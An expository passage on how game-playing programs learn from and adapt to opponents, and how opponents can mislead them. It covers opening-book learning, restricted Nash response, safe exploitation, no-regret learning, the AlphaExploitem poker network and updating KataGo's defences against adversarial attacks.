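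Buro's method stores past games as a tree of moves and labels the end of each line with the result. At every position, it also adds the most promising untried move, with the program's estimate of how good it is. It then works backwards from the ends of the lines, assuming each side picks its best option.

Suppose Logistello opens with move A and loses by 10 discs. It estimates an untried alternative to its third move at +2 and a different opening, B, at −1. If the opponent had nothing better earlier in the line, A is now worth +2, because the program can change its third move. It therefore opens with A again and tries the alternative. If that loses as well, B becomes the better opening.

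The program can also copy an opponent who beats it. When the two next meet with colours reversed, it plays the moves that beat it, so the opponent has to find an answer to his own winning line. Buro notes that even a stronger opponent eventually ends up playing against himself.

Some programs only become less likely to repeat an opening that failed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Marty Hirsch, who wrote the chess program MChess Pro, warned that this narrows the opening book over time and may tailor it to one opponent at the expense of others. His program also added new moves when they led to good positions.

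Book learning works only when the same position comes up again, so it does little against a general strategy such as the cyclic attack on KataGo.

### Choosing among prepared strategies

Polaris, a limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta, had several strategies prepared for its 2008 match against professionals and chose among them as it played. This approach lets a program adapt to some extent without inventing a new strategy during a match.

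Using prepared strategies also limits the program's losses if it chooses badly. If none of the strategies has an exploitability above 50 mbb a hand, the program's expected loss can't exceed 50 mbb on any hand, whichever strategy it uses. This holds even if the opponent knows exactly what makes the program switch.

A program with several strategies has difficulty telling which works best, because even an edge of 50 mbb a hand takes tens of thousands of hands to detect, according to the games-to-profit formula. If it judged its strategies only by the chips they won, it would learn very little in a match of a few thousand hands. It can learn more from each hand by estimating how its other strategies would have done with the same cards.

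Programs that play StarCraft in annual tournaments face a similar choice. They can save files after one game and read them before the next, and many record which of their opening plans have worked against each opponent. If the opponent never changes, choosing a plan is the gambling-machine problem from the first section, and a rule such as UCB1 will eventually find the best one. If the opponent keeps records too, a plan may stop working soon after the program settles on it.

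### Teaching a program a false pattern

An opponent can create a pattern, wait for the program to respond to it, and then exploit the response. In the online discussion of Billings's contest, Mark Zwicker proposed alternating rock and paper for the first 50 rounds. He expected to lose while the program learned the pattern, and then to win more than 100 rounds by departing from it.

An opponent may lose nothing by teaching an agent to expect a pattern. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might play uniformly at random until at least 15 of its opponent's last 20 moves are the same, then play the move that beats that one. This rule seems cautious, since a player who chose at random would almost never trigger it.

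An opponent who knows the rule starts by playing rock 20 times. The program is still playing at random, so he breaks even on average. In round 21 it switches to paper, and he switches to scissors and wins. Each round removes one rock from the last 20 moves and adds one scissors, so he wins six rounds before the program goes back to random play. He then plays rock for 15 rounds, again breaking even on average, and wins another six.

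After the first cycle, an opponent who knows how the program adapts gains 6 points every 21 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, he wins about 282 points on average. Against a naive opponent who plays rock every time, the program would win about 980.

When some results matter more than others, misleading an adaptive agent can be worthwhile even if it requires heavy losses. A chess player could deliberately lose several casual games to make a program favor a bad opening, then beat that opening in a tournament. A poker player could similarly establish a false habit in small pots, then depart from it in large ones.

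### Restricted Nash response

One remedy is to respond less strongly to an apparent weakness. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a method called restricted Nash response. The program models its opponent from his play so far. It then constructs a modified game in which the opponent must follow that model with probability *p* and can otherwise play however he likes. The program finds an equilibrium of the modified game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium in the real game.

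In the notation used earlier, with *m* for the model, the program chooses the strategy *x* that maximises

*p* × *u*(*x*, *m*) + (1 − *p*) × min over *q* of *u*(*x*, *q*).

If *p* is 0, this gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy. If *p* is 1, it gives the best response to the model. For values in between, the program gives up some profit against the model to reduce what it could lose if the model is wrong.

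Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. The table covers two models: an opponent who always plays rock, and the earlier program, which plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Results are in average points per round.

| Program's strategy | Against always rock | Against 40/30/30 | Against the worst possible opponent | Chosen for always rock when *p* is | Chosen for 40/30/30 when *p* is |
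|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move one-third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 33% | below 83% |
| Rock one-third, paper two-thirds | +0.67 | +0.067 | −0.33 | 33% to 67% | 83% to 95% |
| Always paper | +1 | +0.1 | −1 | above 67% | above 95% |

The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the available profit at one-third of the risk. The 40/30/30 bias is so small that it is worth exploiting only if the program is very confident in its model. An opponent who always plays rock is worth exploiting at much lower confidence.

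If the program in the false-pattern example used the middle strategy instead of always playing paper, the opponent's trick would earn him about 94 points in 1,000 rounds instead of 282. The program would still win about 650 points from someone who always played rock. The trick would still work, though, because the method limits how much the program can lose per round but not how often it can lose that amount.

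### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, study a stricter remedy that keeps the full equilibrium guarantee, in which the program risks only points its opponent has already given it. They call a mistake a gift if it leaves the opponent worse off even against an equilibrium strategy.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well on average against the random player. A program therefore can't exploit an opponent in this game without risking a loss.

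Suppose a player who takes too long forfeits the round and loses a point. If the opponent does this once while the program is playing at random, the program has been given 1 point. It can bank that point and use any strategy whose worst-case loss is no larger than the balance. If it thinks its opponent favours rock, it could play paper for one round, which risks the whole point. Or it could play the one-third rock, two-thirds paper mixture for at least three rounds, since each risks only a third of a point.

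After every round, the program updates the bank by the average amount its strategy would earn against the move the opponent just made. With the mixture, an opponent's rock adds 0.67 points, and his paper or scissors subtracts 0.33. If he favours rock, the bank tends to grow and the program can continue. If the bank falls below a third of a point, the program has to move closer to random play, and at zero it must play completely at random. The bank never goes below zero, so the program's expected total doesn't either, no matter how the opponent has misled it.

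The program can't risk everything it has won, because some of that comes from luck. Suppose it plays the first round at random and, if it wins, risks that point by playing paper. An opponent who knows this plays scissors and takes the point back. If the program loses the first round, the opponent keeps his point. The program therefore ends with 0 after a win, 0 after a tie and −1 after a loss, for an average of −0.33.

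Poker contains gifts, such as when an opponent folds a hand that cannot lose. But the program often can't see what its opponent folded. To stay safe, it has to assume the fold was reasonable, so it misses some gifts and exploits its opponent less than it could.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

Unlike restricted Nash response and safe exploitation, no-regret learning does not need a model of the opponent. A program's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. A method is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

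In a two-player zero-sum game, a program with low average regret earns an average payoff at least close to the value of the game. Some fixed move would have averaged at least that value against whatever mixture of moves the opponent used, and the program's average falls short of that move's by at most its average regret.

A standard method, often called Hedge, gives each move a weight. In rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds, it starts all three weights at 1. After each round, it raises the weight of the move that would have won and lowers the weight of the move that would have lost, each by about 5%. It then picks its next move at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The expected regret over *T* rounds is at most √(2*T* ln 3), or about 47 points in 1,000 rounds.

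Against Hedge, an opponent who knows the method and all its weights can win at most about 47 points on average. Hedge would win about 976 points against someone who always plays rock. FREQBOT2, which adapts without randomising, lost nearly every round to its most successful opponent.

The false-pattern trick also loses the opponent more points than it wins. If he starts with 20 rocks, Hedge favours paper from the second round and gains about 5.5 points on average over those 20 rounds. By the end of them, it plays paper 65% of the time. If he then switches to scissors, he gains only about 2 points before the weights of rock and paper become equal.

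The guarantee is weaker over a short match. If the adjustments are sized for a 50-round match, the limit is about 10 points, or 0.2 a round. In a large game such as poker, a program can't keep a weight for every possible strategy, and it often doesn't learn what its other options would have earned. Programs such as Cepheus did their no-regret learning before release, when they could play both sides and see all the cards.

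### Steering a program that learns

In a game that isn't zero-sum, an opponent can take advantage of a no-regret learner. In the earlier game of Chicken, if the opponent always drives on, the program soon learns to swerve almost every time. Its regret is small because swerving was the best reply to the opponent's moves, but the opponent gets the highest score in the game. The program's ability to adapt makes it easier to bully than a fixed program that always drives on.

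*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an opponent can always do about as well against a no-regret learner as he could by announcing the best fixed strategy in advance. Against some common learning methods, he can do even better by changing his play at the right moment.

| Opponent plays | Learner plays X | Learner plays Y | Learner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
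| A | Learner +0.1, opponent 0 | Learner −1, opponent −2 | Learner 0, opponent −2 |
| B | Learner −1, opponent 0 | Learner +1, opponent −2 | Learner 0, opponent +2 |

The opponent wants to play B while the learner plays Z, but the most he can get from a fixed mixture of A and B is 0. If he plays B more than half the time, the learner does better with Y than with Z. If he plays B half the time or less, he makes no profit on average when the learner plays Z.

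Instead, the opponent plays A for 500 rounds and then B for 500. Suppose the learner always chooses the option that would have earned the most so far. After the first half, X has a total of 50, Z has 0 and Y has −500. When the opponent switches to B, the learner stays with X for about 50 rounds, until its total falls to zero, and then moves to Z. Y would now be the best reply, but its total after the first half is so low that the learner avoids it until the end. The opponent collects 2 points a round for about 450 rounds, or about 900 in total.

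The learner finishes with about 0 points and no regret, since no single option would have earned more than 0 over the full 1,000 rounds. But it would have gained 450 points by playing Y in every round where it played Z. Some learning methods also keep regret over such swaps small. Deng and colleagues show that against those methods, an opponent can't do noticeably better than by committing to a fixed strategy.

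### AlphaExploitem and its opponents

Recent poker programs learn how to adapt from examples. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network whose input includes every action and revealed card from its earlier hands against the same opponent. One part of the network summarises each past hand, another combines the summaries, and the program uses the result to help choose its next action. Earlier programs of this type mostly used statistics that people had designed, such as how often an opponent raised.

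The network trained against strong versions of itself, a wider collection of its past versions, and deliberately weak players, including a "maniac" that nearly always raised and a "folder" that nearly always gave up. The researchers tested the network against the weak players from training and others it had not faced. The games were Kuhn poker, which has three cards in its two-player form, and Leduc hold'em, which has six.

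The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column averages the paper's figures for the best fixed reply to each opponent.

| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem, history shown | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 8 from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, 12 new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, 7 from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
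| Kuhn, 7 new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

AlphaExploitem won at least twice as much as the equilibrium strategy in every group when it could see its record of earlier hands. Without the record, the same network won at most half as much, so most of the advantage came from adapting to the opponent. The results against new players suggest that it learned to recognise general styles, although many of the new players in Leduc were only variations on the old ones, such as a softer maniac.

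Murgoci and colleagues write that, in Leduc, the network without its history still did noticeably better than the equilibrium strategy against both groups of players. Their figures support this for the players from training but not for the new players, against whom the network won 0.52 and the equilibrium strategy won 0.53.

AlphaExploitem also played against an equilibrium strategy. In Leduc, its losses shrank during training until it nearly broke even. The researchers take this as evidence that learning to exploit weak players did not make the program itself weak. But Hyperborean 2009 also lost little to near-equilibrium play and was still highly exploitable. The researchers do not report AlphaExploitem's exploitability.

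None of the test opponents adapted to AlphaExploitem. One of the new Kuhn players alternated between the maniac and the folder every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. By the paper's figures, a player who always knew which style was in use could win an average of 0.625 a hand, while the best single reply to the mixture wins 0.333. The program did have some practice against opponents that reacted to it, since it played past versions of itself that could also see earlier hands. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how it performs against changing opponents in general.

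AlphaExploitem's weights stay the same while it plays, so it is a fixed policy with a memory, like IOCAINEBOT. Players could tell each other which false patterns fool it, as they could with the much simpler program that waited for 15 rocks.

Other recent results leave the same gap. Cai and colleagues used written notes to help a language model, but it faced only opponents with fixed strategies. An earlier poker program, from the 2024 paper *In-context exploiter for extensive-form games*, also read complete hand histories. Murgoci and colleagues say it is unclear whether its training and testing included enough different weak opponents. Some of the best evidence about adaptive programs facing people who also adapt still comes from Brockbank's second experiment with students.

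### Updating a defence while attackers learn

After nine rounds of attack and defence failed to make KataGo safe, Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that keep updating as attackers learn. An attacker would have to find a new weakness while the program was repairing the last one.

Their experiments give this idea some indirect support. Training KataGo to beat the latest adversary took an average of about 31 processor-days per round, so a developer with 31 processors could finish such a repair in about a day. But they did not test a defence that learned during the attack, so we don't know how hard one would be to attack.

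The updates would also have to address the weakness that opponents are exploiting. KataGo's successive networks showed that more training may do little until it includes positions from the attack itself.

An attacker who can download the program may do all his practice in private. The program he is attacking then has no games to learn from until he uses the finished attack, so it can't prevent his first win, though it may stop him from repeating it. Hyatt's book learning prevented such repeats in chess, where avoiding one losing line was often enough. A Go program would need many examples of a new attack. It could create them by playing against itself from positions in the lost game, much as KataGo's developers did with the cyclic attack. Its opponents would then choose some of its training positions, and a group could try to influence what it learned by losing or winning games on purpose.
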